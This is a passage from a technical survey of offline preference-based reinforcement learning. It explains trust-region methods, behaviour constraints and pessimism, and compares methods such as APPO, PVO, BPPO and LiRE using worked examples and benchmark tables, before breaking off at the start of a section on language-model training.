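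log π(a₁) − log π(a₂) = Q(a₁) − Q(a₂) + (1/λ) · [ log μ(a₁) − log μ(a₂) ]

Because the equation contains only differences, BPR does not need to calculate Z, which would require a sum over all actions. The equation's solution is π proportional to μ^(1/λ) · exp(Q). With λ = 1, the setting used in the main experiments, this is the KL solution for β = 1. Only the way BPR fits the policy is new. It still learns Q with Bellman backups and uses the lower of two estimates to limit overestimation.

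BPR averaged 91.3 on nine locomotion datasets and 82.8 on six AntMaze datasets, compared with 88.5 and 76.9 for ReBRAC. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt also tested a version that estimates only the value of the recorded behaviour and improves on it once. It averaged 80.0 on the six locomotion datasets without expert data, close to full BPR's 82.7, but only 29.0 on the four larger AntMaze datasets, where full BPR averaged 78.0. Good locomotion scores, including those of DPPO, CPL and OPPO, are therefore weak evidence that a method can join parts of different runs.

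Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026) remove the value function in *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*. They work on tasks with rare rewards, where value estimates easily become too optimistic about states and actions that the dataset covers poorly. Their method builds on contrastive preference learning and treats successful runs as preferred both to failures in the dataset and to synthetic behaviour outside it.

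The synthetic failures directly address unseen actions. In the example of the lift and the swing, an added comparison in which the lift is preferred to the unseen action has a loss of 0.29 for the first policy and 3.5 for the second. Qiu and colleagues report substantially better final performance and faster learning than earlier methods on sparse-reward benchmarks. The approach assumes that the synthetic behaviour is worse. If an unrecorded action is better than the successful one, the added comparison trains the policy to avoid it.

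## Trust-region methods and how the three approaches differ

Trust-region methods compare each new policy only with the previous one, unlike behaviour constraints. They come from online reinforcement learning, where the agent collects new data after every update.

### Why an estimate holds only near the current policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly to raise its expected return. They run the current policy π, estimate the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) of the actions it took, and make actions with positive advantages more likely.

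The return of a new policy π′ equals the return of π plus the advantages that π′ collects in the states it visits. But the samples come from the states that π visits. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore start from an approximation called the surrogate:

L(π′) = J(π) + Σ over s of ρ(s) · Σ over a of π′(a|s) · A(s, a)

Here J(π) is the return of π, and ρ(s) is the discounted number of times π visits state s. The surrogate is accurate for very small changes to the policy but can be badly wrong for large ones, even if every advantage is exact.

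Suppose the robot arm can move slowly or fast and then hold the cup firmly or loosely, with these returns:

| Movement | Firm grip | Loose grip |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| fast | 0.8 | 0 |

The current policy moves slowly 99% of the time and always grips firmly, for a return of 0.503. Moving fast every time would add 0.297. A looser grip gains 0.1 in the slow runs and loses 0.8 in the few fast runs, so it seems to add 0.091 on average. For a policy that always moves fast with a loose grip, the surrogate's predicted return is 0.891, but the true return is 0 because the arm drops the cup every time. A smaller change, to 6% fast movement and 5% loose grip, has a predicted return of 0.523 and a true return of 0.520.

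Schulman and colleagues prove a limit on this error. Let α be the largest change in action probabilities in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, and let A_max be the largest absolute advantage. Then

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4γ · A_max · α² / (1 − γ)²

The possible gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α², so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the return. With γ = 0.9 and A_max = 1, the penalty is 0.036 for α = 0.01 and 3.6 for α = 0.1.

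### TRPO and PPO

Following this bound exactly would make the steps very small. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) instead maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a limit δ. It then runs the new policy to collect trajectories for the next update, which is limited by its KL divergence from that policy.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaces the KL limit with a simpler rule. Let w be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. For each sample, PPO maximises

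min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any w outside the range with its nearest end. Suppose an action had a probability of 10% and ε is 0.2. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 12%. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rising once the probability falls to 8%.

The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of a bad action has risen from 10% to 15%, the objective uses the unclipped ratio of 1.5, so the gradient still acts to lower that probability. Clipping removes the gain in the objective from leaving the range, but the policy can still leave it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region that avoids TRPO's more computationally intensive calculations.

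PPO makes several passes over each batch of samples, which can cause destructively large policy updates unless their size is limited. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO scored 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with the best-performing KL penalty, and −0.39 with neither. After its passes over a batch, PPO runs the updated policy in the environment to collect the next one.

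### Drift over many small updates

Fresh samples correct mistakes that a small step does not prevent. Without them, the policy can still move arbitrarily far from the data over many updates, even if each update is limited.

Suppose a cloned policy gives a 1% probability to a motor command that is missing from the logs, and the value function overvalues this command by 1 relative to the other actions. Each update maximises the average Q minus 2 times the KL divergence from the previous policy. This is the KL problem from the last section with the previous policy in place of the behaviour policy, so each update multiplies the command's odds by exp(0.5).

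| Updates | Limit measured from the previous policy | Limit measured from the data policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 1.6% |

Each update has a KL divergence of at most about 0.03, and the divergences of the first ten updates add up to 0.15. But the divergence between the tenth policy and the original one is 2.1. If the value estimates stay constant, ten updates with a penalty weight of 2 have the same effect as one update with a weight of 0.2.

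Clipping has the same problem. If each update raises an action's probability by the full 20%, the probability grows from 1% to about 95% in 25 updates.

If a command really is better by 1, a fixed anchor would also hold it at 1.6%, while a moving anchor would let the policy adopt it. Drift is therefore useful when the values are right, especially if the best behaviour is rare in the data. Several offline methods keep the moving anchor and control the error in another way.

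### Re-estimating values pessimistically

APPO uses exactly this exponential update. It keeps its guarantee because Kang and Oh re-estimate the values pessimistically in every round.

In a one-step version of the example, no recorded pair contains the unseen command, so APPO can lower the command's value to the minimum the function class allows without a penalty for disagreeing with the fitted reward. If that minimum is 1 below the value of the other actions, then with the same step size as before, each update multiplies the command's odds by exp(−0.5) instead of exp(0.5). After ten rounds, its probability falls from 1% to about 0.007%.

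*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, from June 2026, combines the same kind of update with pessimism in an algorithm called OPAC. In each round, OPAC chooses a reward function r and a value function f together, by minimising

(value of the policy's actions − value of recorded actions) + β · (Bellman error of f under r) + β · (preference loss of r)

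OPAC updates the policy and forms the final mixture of policies in the same way as APPO. But APPO fits its reward model only once, while OPAC adjusts the reward again for each policy.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, OPAC's loss relative to the best policy shrinks as H² · √(C/n), where n is the number of labelled pairs, H is the number of steps in each trajectory, and C is the per-step concentrability of the best policy. APPO's bound uses per-trajectory concentrability, which can be far larger.

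OPAC's theorem assumes a single behaviour policy whose choices depend only on the current state and time step. This assumption rules out the earlier example of gentle and quick movements, where the second movement depended on the first and good per-step coverage was not enough for any algorithm. A policy that satisfies the assumption would sometimes be gentle at both steps, and comparisons with those runs would show which style the person prefers. Data pooled from several controllers can violate the assumption in the same way as the example, because the first action gives information about which controller is acting. The assumption is therefore doubtful for many mixed-quality datasets.

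### Keeping the moving reference within the data

A second solution is to let the policy change but restrict it to recorded actions. The exponential update can do this in principle, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeatedly updates the reference policy in this way. With a finite table of states and actions, its method can learn the best policy that the dataset covers.

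Neural networks do not keep these zeros. A policy that outputs a normal distribution over motor commands gives every command some probability, and small errors add up over many updates. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by training only on recorded actions. Their method, STR, copies each one with a weight of

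(π(a|s) / μ(a|s)) · exp(A(s, a) / λ)

where π is the current policy, μ is an estimate of the behaviour policy, and λ controls the step size. The ratio corrects for the fact that the actions come from μ instead of π. Once π has made a recorded action more likely, the ratio raises its weight in the next update, so a rare good action can eventually become the usual choice. An unseen command never appears in the sum, so the update never copies it.

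With exact values, STR improves its policy until it reaches the best one within the support of the data. With estimated values, Mao and colleagues prove only a bound on how much each update can worsen the policy. This bound assumes that the data cover every policy visited during training.

Their experiments, which used true rewards, include an informative comparison with MPO, an online algorithm that reweights actions drawn from its own current policy. These are some of the scores:

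| Dataset | MPO | STR |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 27.4 | 20.6 |
| Hopper random | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 51.6 | 47.5 |
| Hopper medium | 0.7 | 101.3 |
| HalfCheetah expert | −3.8 | 95.2 |

MPO matched or beat STR on these three varied datasets but failed completely on the two narrow ones. We would expect this from the drift argument, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways. Across all 15 locomotion datasets, MPO averaged 14.3, IQL 68.9 and STR 77.5.

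STR also did better than methods with a fixed anchor when the data were very poor. On HalfCheetah's random data it scored 20.6, compared with 6.1 for AWAC, which always copies from the original data distribution, and 2.6 for behavioural cloning.

### Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization

Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that PPO's caution is already close to what offline learning needs. Their method, BPPO, has five steps:

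1. Train a policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Estimate Q and V for the recorded behaviour, using recorded next actions in the backups.
3. Take states from the dataset, sample actions from the current reference policy, and update with PPO's clipped objective.
4. If the new policy has a higher return, make it the reference for the next update.
5. Shrink the clipping range and repeat from step 3.

The theory extends the TRPO bound to states taken from a dataset. If d is the size of the step, e is the reference policy's average distance from the cloned policy, and m measures how badly the cloned policy fits the data, then the true gain is at least

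estimated gain − 4γ · A_max · d · (d + e + m/2)

This simplified version uses d for both the average and the largest change. The farther the reference has moved from the data, the smaller the next step has to be. But the bound assumes the advantages are exact, so it does not cover the error in the drift example, where the value of an unseen command was wrong.

BPPO reduces that error by continuing to use the value estimates for the original behaviour. This is reasonable only while the policy stays near that behaviour, so the clipping range has to shrink. In most experiments the range parameter starts at 0.25 and falls by 4% at each of the first 200 steps. On two Hopper datasets, this decay kept the ratios of the policy's probabilities to the cloned policy's within the original range, whereas without it the probabilities moved well away from the cloned policy's and training could collapse.

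The schedule alone doesn't guarantee this. If every step replaced the reference and used its full allowance, an action's probability could still grow by a factor of about 70,000. The observed closeness must therefore also depend on the updates using much less than their full allowance.

With true rewards, the average scores on D4RL were:

| Tasks | Cloned policy | IQL | BPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion datasets | 61.7 | 76.9 | 83.4 |
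| Eight robot-hand datasets | 16.5 | 14.8 | 36.4 |
| Three kitchen datasets | 48.0 | 53.3 | 70.3 |
| Six AntMaze datasets | 40.8 | 63.0 | 80.6 |

BPPO also outperformed a version that kept the cloned policy as its only reference, so updating the reference helped. It outperformed versions that re-estimated Q by ordinary Q-learning for each new policy as well, so APPO's repeated re-estimation is not enough by itself, and its pessimism also matters.

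These results have two important qualifications. On the four larger mazes, Zhuang and colleagues cloned only the successful runs, which requires knowing which runs succeeded. More seriously, step 4 runs the policies in the environment to compare their returns. In *Uni-O4*, Lei, He and colleagues (2023) criticise this dependence on online evaluation. They say BPPO needs it because BPPO's errors can accumulate as the reference moves.

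Uni-O4 replaces the online test with an offline one. It simulates both policies in a learned model of the environment and sums IQL's Q-values over the simulated steps. On locomotion tasks, this test was right about 80% of the time. Uni-O4 also starts from four different cloned policies to represent several kinds of recorded behaviour. It averaged 66.1 on the 20 datasets outside AntMaze, versus 62.7 for BPPO.

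Neither BPPO nor Uni-O4 was designed for preference data. BPPO's test needs returns, which a preference dataset does not contain, and asking people to compare the new policies would mean collecting new data. Uni-O4 could use a fitted reward, but its test would then share the reward model's errors, so a policy that exploits an overrated action would look like an improvement.

### The three approaches compared

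| | Pessimism | Behaviour constraint | Trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Estimated rewards or values | Distance from the behaviour policy, or the set of allowed actions | Change in one update |
| Anchor | The evidence in the data | The behaviour policy, which stays fixed | The previous policy, which moves |
| Coverage needed | The policy it is meant to match, in the best case | Good actions must be common enough for the constraint to allow them | Fresh samples, or data that cover every policy visited on the way |
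| When most data are bad | Can find good behaviour that is rare but covered; too strong a penalty leads to imitation | A KL penalty holds the policy near bad behaviour; a support constraint can still select rare good actions | Can move far from bad behaviour, towards either good or overvalued actions |
| When the reward model is wrong | Helps only if the penalty covers reward uncertainty | Limits harm from overrated rare actions, but not common ones | Slows the harm without preventing it |
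| Main tuning parameter | Penalty weight or width of the confidence set | Penalty weight β or support threshold | KL limit, clipping range or step size, together with the number of updates |

The boundaries are less clear in practice, since CQL's pessimism also acts as a behaviour constraint. The table still helps predict failures. For example, if a fitted reward overrates an action that is common in the data, a tighter trust region will only delay the policy's move towards it.

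### Combining the approaches

A trust region and a behaviour constraint can work together because the trust region affects how quickly the policy changes, while the behaviour constraint determines where it stops. In the drift example, suppose the objective for each update subtracts 2 times the KL divergence from the data policy and 2 times the KL divergence from the previous policy. The overvalued command then rises from 1% to 1.3%, 1.4% and 1.5%, and levels off at 1.6%, the same limit as with the behaviour constraint alone. Language-model training with PPO often combines clipping for each update with a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

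APPO and OPAC combine a trust region with pessimism, while STR combines a trust region with a support constraint. BPPO starts at the data policy and relies on progressively smaller steps to stay near it.

A fixed limit can also make later preference learning safer. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) clones an expert from demonstrations, then considers only policies whose trajectories resemble the clone's. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, searches among these policies by asking for new comparisons online. The allowed distance shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. This works because the demonstrations come from an expert. If they were mediocre, more data would restrict the search more tightly to mediocre behaviour.

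Each added safeguard brings another setting to choose. Zhuang and colleagues note that the settings of most offline algorithms are chosen by running policies in the environment, and that there is no satisfactory way to choose them from the dataset alone. Preference data makes this harder, because the score used to compare two settings must come from a fitted reward or new human judgements.

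## What the experiments show about mixed-quality data

If an algorithm would score just as well without any information about the task, a policy it trains on preferences may not have learned the task from the labels, even if that policy scores almost as well as one trained on true rewards.

### Good scores with uninformative rewards

Shin and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 17 offline datasets. They replaced every reward with the dataset's average reward, or with zero, and retrained the policies. These are some of the returns for advantage-weighted regression, averaged over three runs:

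| Dataset | True rewards | Constant reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah random | 11 | −49 | −48 |
| Maze2D medium | 135 | 31 | 35 |

Training with a constant reward did slightly better than training with the true reward on both Hopper datasets, but 77% worse on the maze. Shin and colleagues report a 67% drop on the maze because they compare the true-reward score with the best of several uninformative baselines, including one that appears to be a random policy.

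With zero rewards, advantage-weighted regression gives every recorded action the same weight and becomes behavioural cloning, so it does well wherever copying does well. The true reward mattered most when the data came from random behaviour or from trips to many different goals. Without it, scores fell by at least a quarter on only five of the 17 datasets, and Shin and colleagues kept those five for their preference experiments.

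Some of this insensitivity may come from the algorithm. On Hopper's expert data, it scored only 572 with true rewards, although the recorded runs average about 3,500. If an algorithm makes poor use of good rewards, removing them won't lower its score much.

### Why wrong rewards can work

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found the same effect with stronger algorithms. They trained about 16,000 agents with five methods, including CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer. The wrong rewards were zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. On some datasets, policies trained on these rewards did much better than the recorded behaviour, so imitation cannot fully explain the effect.

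Li and colleagues trace the effect to a combination of pessimism and biased data. Suppose an operator stops the robot arm whenever it tilts the cup too far. In some recorded state, a level movement leads to more recorded states, while a tilting movement leads to a state where every log ends. If all rewards are 0, γ = 0.9, and a pessimistic algorithm assigns a value of −10 to anything beyond the end of the logs, then the level movement is worth 0 and the tilt −9. The policy therefore keeps the cup level, even though the rewards don't penalize spills. A policy that copies the data will tilt the cup as often as it was tilted in the logs.

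Misleading rewards require stronger pessimism. If every step earns −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, staying level forever is worth −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. If the algorithm also assigns −10 to states beyond the logs, tilting is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, so the two actions tie. If it assigns −20 instead, tilting is worth −19 and the policy stays level.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it is given while staying within the recorded states and actions over the long run. If every policy that does this is also good under the true reward, the algorithm will find a good policy even with a wrong reward. Li and colleagues call data that meet this condition positively biased.

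In Hopper and Walker2d data, longer runs often tend to have higher returns because a run ends when the robot falls. This bias is weaker in the medium-replay data, which come from many versions of the policy and contain many ways to stay upright. HalfCheetah runs all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. With wrong rewards, most HalfCheetah policies did no better than copying the data.

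Performance with wrong rewards also depended on the algorithm. ATAC and PSPI, two actor–critic methods with provable pessimism, generally did well on the strongly biased datasets, while IQL and CQL did so only sometimes. IQL was more robust than CQL.

Li and colleagues made success easier by removing the transitions that end in a fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data before training on wrong rewards. Offline algorithms usually set the value after a fall to 0, which favors falling when all other steps have negative rewards. With those transitions removed, a fall led outside the data instead.

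### Checking whether the labels helped

Despite these results, D4RL scores can show which of two methods produced the better policy from the same data. But the score alone does not show that a method learned what people wanted, because on Hopper's medium data, a preference method could match the true-reward score with a reward model that had learned nothing.

Li and colleagues recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones. They also propose measuring data bias by dividing the best possible return by the largest shortfall from it among policies trained on three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of these policies earns 80, the bias is 100/20 = 5. If that policy earns 0, the bias is 1. With ATAC, the bias was infinite on the expert data for Hopper and Walker2d because even the worst policy matched the best return.

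A simple check for methods that fit a reward model is to train with zero rewards, learned rewards and true rewards, then calculate how much of the performance gap between zero and true rewards the learned rewards close. Methods without a reward model need a different control, such as training on shuffled preference labels.

Mixed-quality data is a better test of preference learning than expert data because it contains many ways to behave. A policy that stays close to the dataset still has many options, and its choice among them depends on the reward. Li and colleagues point out that diverse data can therefore hurt performance when the rewards are poor.

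### Datasets on which the reward matters

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built mixed-quality datasets from Meta-World's simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, they trained soft actor-critic online with the true reward, aiming to stop when it succeeded about half the time. The medium-replay dataset contains everything recorded in three such training runs, including the poor early attempts. Because they checked progress only every 50,000 steps, success rates at the end of recording ranged from 32% on a sweeping task to 78% on lever pulling.

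Averaged over the eight tasks, IQL succeeded 86% of the time with true rewards and 10% of the time with zero rewards. Random rewards gave similar results to zero rewards, and reversed rewards almost always led to failure. Even with zero rewards, though, IQL opened the drawer 26% of the time and swept a puck into a hole 25% of the time.

Using Meta-World does not guarantee this separation. Li and colleagues also used it, but their datasets for each task contained ten runs of a scripted controller and 100 noisy versions of it. ATAC and PSPI generally did at least as well as copying on those data, even with wrong rewards.

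Later papers adopted Choi and colleagues' protocol. A script cuts random pairs of 25-step segments from the data and compares their true total rewards. The reward at each step is between 0 and 10, so a segment's total can reach 250. The script labels the pair a tie if the totals differ by less than 12.5, and otherwise always labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. Each method trains on 500 or 1,000 of these labels. Success rates are averages over several training runs with different random seeds.

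### APPO and its baselines

In their APPO paper, Kang and Oh compare the adversarial value-learning method with four baselines on these datasets. The table shows success rates in percent with 500 labels, then averages for both label counts. The zero-reward column comes from Choi and colleagues. DPPO fits a policy directly to the preferences, and IPL stands for inverse preference learning.

| Task | IQL, zero rewards | IQL, learned reward | Preference Transformer | DPPO | IPL | APPO | IQL, true rewards |
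|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 12 | 10 | 23 | 4 | 35 | 54 | 88 |
| Press button, with wall | 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 | 64 | 56 |
| Close box | 0.5 | 29 | 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 93 |
| Turn dial | 16 | 61 | 69 | 27 | 32 | 81 | 75 |
| Sweep | 0.2 | 87 | 43 | 10 | 27 | 27 | 98 |
| Sweep into hole | 25 | 28 | 21 | 23 | 32 | 24 | 79 |
| Open drawer | 26 | 98 | 89 | 36 | 19 | 88 | 100 |
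| Pull lever | 1 | 79 | 82 | 10 | 31 | 76 | 98 |
| Average, 500 labels | 10 | 49 | 41 | 15 | 24 | 54 | 86 |
| Average, 1,000 labels | 10 | 51 | 39 | 16 | 30 | 56 | 86 |

Kang and Oh rank the five preference methods on each task and average the ranks over both label counts. APPO has the best average rank (2.1), followed by IQL with a learned reward (2.3), IPL and Preference Transformer (3.1 each), and DPPO (4.4).

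Despite this small difference in rank, the methods perform very differently on individual tasks. On the button task with a wall, APPO succeeds 64% of the time, while IQL with a learned reward almost never succeeds. On the sweeping task, IQL succeeds 87% of the time and APPO 27%. Variation between runs is too small to explain either gap, and both gaps recur with 1,000 labels. The average rank is therefore a poor guide to which method will work on a new task.

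On the sweep-into task, all five methods score between 21 and 32, while the zero-reward control scores 25. Without the control, these results might look like partial success. Averaged over all tasks, DPPO scores only five points above the control.

APPO outperforms IQL trained with true rewards on the dial task and on the button task with a wall, so the true-reward column is not an upper limit. This suggests that IQL itself limits performance on these tasks. Kang and Oh did not run APPO with true rewards, so the comparison does not show whether APPO's reward model is better than the true reward.

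Doubling the number of labels changed each method's average by at most about six points, and Preference Transformer's average fell slightly. Choi and colleagues likewise found that IQL with a standard reward model stayed below 50% on three of the tasks even with 2,000 labels. Collecting more random comparisons alone is unlikely to close the gap to true rewards.

These rankings also differ from those on D4RL. Preference Transformer did much better than the standard reward model in AntMaze but does worse here on average. DPPO beat IQL trained on true rewards on D4RL's medium-expert locomotion data but comes last here. The lack of a wrong-reward control on D4RL may be only part of the reason, since the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

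### PVO and a better-tuned IQL

In their 2026 paper on PVO, which trains a value function on differences between pairs of segments, Kang and Oh repeated the comparison with a stronger version of IQL. The APPO paper had used a value of 3 for the setting that controls how strongly IQL favours actions with high advantages. Kang and Oh tried 3 and 10, and chose 10.

| Data | Labels | IQL, learned reward | APPO | PVO |
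|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-replay | 500 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 66.1 |
| medium-replay | 1,000 | 58.8 | 56.1 | 69.1 |
| medium-expert | 500 | 57.8 | 25.5 | 68.1 |
| medium-expert | 1,000 | 67.8 | 22.8 | 73.0 |

APPO's advantage over IQL on the medium-replay data disappears in this comparison. On the button task with a wall, IQL's success rate rises from 0.3% to 14% with 500 labels, still far below APPO's 64%. PVO has the best average in all four rows, but APPO remains better than PVO on both button tasks with 1,000 labels.

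"Medium-expert" means something different here than in D4RL, where experts supply half the data. In these datasets, a twelfth of the runs come from an expert on the exact task, another twelfth from experts on variants of the task, and a sixth from experts on other tasks. A third of the runs are fully random, and in the last third the controller acts randomly half the time. All the actions also have added noise. APPO does especially badly on these data, succeeding less than 4% of the time on the sweeping task, where IQL reaches 99%.

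PVO's lead on medium-expert data depends heavily on the dial task. With 1,000 labels, PVO turns the dial 77% of the time and IQL 27%. Without this task, IQL would average 73.7 and PVO 72.5.

Kang and Oh also tested Flow to Better, which imitates improved trajectories that a generative model produces. With 1,000 labels on medium-replay data, it succeeded 98% of the time on the drawer task and 63% on sweeping into a hole, compared with 28% for PVO on the sweeping task. It never succeeded on the other six tasks, although its returns rose during training. On D4RL locomotion, by contrast, it had scored higher than IQL with learned rewards.

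On three locomotion tasks from another benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite, PVO had an average return of 509, IQL 484 and APPO 337. PVO was clearly better at making a two-legged cheetah run, but IQL was better at making a walker walk, with a return of 927 to PVO's 792 when both used 500 labels.

### Worse data and fewer labels

Kang and Oh varied data quality directly by mixing expert and random runs of the dial task. Each dataset had 600 runs, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were random. PVO, IQL and APPO all did worse as the random share grew, and PVO did best at every level.

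This supports the claim that PVO tolerates poor data, but the choice of task favours PVO, since the dial task also gave it its largest lead on medium-expert data. The mixtures are simpler than most real logs. When half the runs are random and half are expert, half of the pairs drawn for comparison contain one of each, and these are easy to judge. A training history contains many levels of skill, so the runs being compared are often closer in quality.

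Kang and Oh also used the dial task to test learning from few labels, this time with medium-replay data. With about 100 comparisons, PVO performed almost as well as it did with larger label sets. In the APPO paper, Kang and Oh report that APPO needed only 100 labels to beat a policy trained on true rewards. These results are encouraging for applications where labels are expensive. But IQL already turns the dial 16% of the time with zero rewards and only 75% with true ones, so labels can improve performance less on this task than on most of the others.

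### How much depends on the reward model

The comparisons of APPO and PVO hold the reward model fixed in order to compare policy-learning methods. Choi and colleagues did the reverse, keeping IQL and changing the way they collected comparisons and fitted the reward. Their averages over the same eight medium-replay datasets, with 500 labels, were:

| Comparisons | Standard model, 300 passes | Standard model, 5,000 passes | Ratio model, 300 passes |
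|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 40.4 | 56.7 | 53.7 |
| Ranked lists (LiRE) | 45.9 | 74.6 | 74.8 |

The standard Bradley–Terry model compares the exponentials of two segments' total rewards. The ratio model instead makes every step's reward positive and sets the probability of preferring segment A to segment B to R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)), where R is the total reward. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves this probability unchanged, but adding a constant to every step does not. The labels therefore leave the scale of the rewards undetermined, which does not affect the best policy, whereas under the standard model they leave an additive constant undetermined, which can.

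Training the standard model for longer raised the average by 16 points with random pairs and 29 points with ranked lists. It also removed most of the ratio model's advantage, which suggests the ratio model had mainly compensated for too little training. With 500 labels, PVO beats IQL by 12 points, so the number of training passes can matter as much as the choice of offline algorithm.

Both of Kang and Oh's papers use 300 passes, so their comparisons show which algorithm performs best with a reward model that could be improved. PVO's lead might shrink with a better reward model, particularly if the PVO loss helps by tolerating reward errors, as Kang and Oh suspect.

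With 500 labels, LiRE's best version, which combines ranked lists with the ratio model, scored 74.8 and PVO scored 66.1. With 1,000 labels, they scored 82.9 and 69.1. LiRE matched PVO's 500-label score with only 200 labels. The comparison is indirect because LiRE chooses which segments to compare, while PVO learned from random pairs. PVO could also use LiRE's reward model, and the combination might do better than either method alone.

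Many people cannot easily work on the same ranked list at once, because each new comparison depends on earlier answers. Ranked lists also don't help with a dataset whose labels already exist. LiRE, which learns from ranked lists, was far from solving every task on medium-expert data. With 500 labels, it closed the box 25% of the time, compared with 41% for DPPO and 65% for IQL trained on true rewards.

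### Scripted and human labels

The preference labels in these tests are unusually easy to learn from because the script that produces them never contradicts itself and compares total rewards, as the reward model assumes people do. This favours methods built on summed reward over methods that assume people judge regret. Choi and colleagues also found that LiRE did better when the script declared fewer ties, since finer distinctions produce longer rankings.

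In tests of LiRE, up to 30% of the labels were reversed at random to imitate human error. LiRE's performance fell less than that of the same reward model trained on random pairs. On the lever task, LiRE with 30% noise even beat the other model without noise. But real mistakes are rarely spread evenly. People find close comparisons harder, and they may consistently overlook the same detail, which is more serious because additional labels will repeat the error.

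Choi and colleagues also tried human labels on a new dataset for pressing a button from above. One author made 200 comparisons for each method. With the standard model, IQL succeeded 38% of the time after learning from random pairs and 78% of the time after learning from ranked lists. With the ratio model, the rates were 43% and 91%. The gains from ranked lists are large, but the test covers one task and one labeler, who knew the research well.

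The 2025 and 2026 tests of DTR, STAR and OPRIDE also used human labels. STAR's test is the strongest of these for robot control because it covers mazes, locomotion and arm tasks. But STAR's lead over DTR was small, and its D4RL results would be easier to interpret with a wrong-reward control. None of these tests used a real robot, so they leave out the sensor faults, wear and delays that affect real recordings.

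### Variance, tuning and missing methods

Success rates often vary widely between training runs. On the box-closing task with 500 labels, Kang and Oh report 31% for PVO and 28% for IQL, with standard deviations of 22 and 29 points. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so the three-point gap is no evidence that either method is better.

Scores for the same method also differ widely between papers. On the same eight medium-replay datasets, IQL with a standard reward model and 500 labels averages 40.4 in Choi and colleagues' paper, 49.2 in the APPO paper and 53.9 in the PVO paper. Part of the increase from 49.2 to 53.9 may come from the new advantage setting. The full range of 13.5 points is slightly larger than PVO's lead over the best of these baselines. The APPO paper also copies the scores for Preference Transformer, DPPO, IPL and IQL with true rewards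 from Choi and colleagues, who used six runs, and compares them with its own five-run averages.

The medium-expert results vary even more. With 1,000 labels on the sweep-into task, IQL with a learned reward scores 8% in the APPO paper and 95% in the PVO paper. Both papers describe the same mixture of controllers, but their datasets were collected separately. The advantage setting also differed, and neither paper separates the effects of these two differences.

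Choosing that setting required running policies in the simulator. PVO has a practical advantage because it adds no settings to IQL's, whereas APPO adds its pessimism weight. For someone who has only offline data, a method that works acceptably with its default settings may be more useful than one that scores higher after tuning.

The main comparisons also omit important methods, since neither of Kang and Oh's papers tests CQL or the trust-region method BPPO. The practical version of APPO leaves out the trust-region update, so its scores don't test trust regions either. A direct test would give CQL, IQL, PVO and BPPO the same reward model and medium-replay data, and choose their settings without running any policy.

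## Fixed preference data in language-model training

A language model is a policy that writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on large amounts of text and example answers, then often on comparisons between responses. When those comparisons are fixed, this last stage is offline preference-based learning.

### Prompts, responses and tokens

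The simplest reinforcement-learning formulation of language-model training treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, so the problem has only one step. A finer formulation treats each token as an action and the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state. The reward then usually arrives with the last token.

The behaviour policy is whatever wrote the responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that preference pairs often come from an older version of the model being trained or from another model family. Many of the responses can therefore be worse than those the current model can already write, which makes the data suboptimal in the same sense as a robot's logs.

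Language-model training differs from robotics in two ways. First, the transitions are known, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. Second, a model can write new responses at any time, and a reward model can score them. But no new human labels arrive, so the scores of unfamiliar responses still depend on the old comparisons. "Offline" training can thus mean that both the responses and the labels are fixed, or only the labels.

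Third, the state is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. The states therefore form a tree, like the one Jiang and Xie used to show how much data a greedy method needs. Unless the network generalises between similar texts, a Bellman backup cannot join the start of one response to the end of another the way it joined the two halves of the cup's journey.

### Over-optimisation

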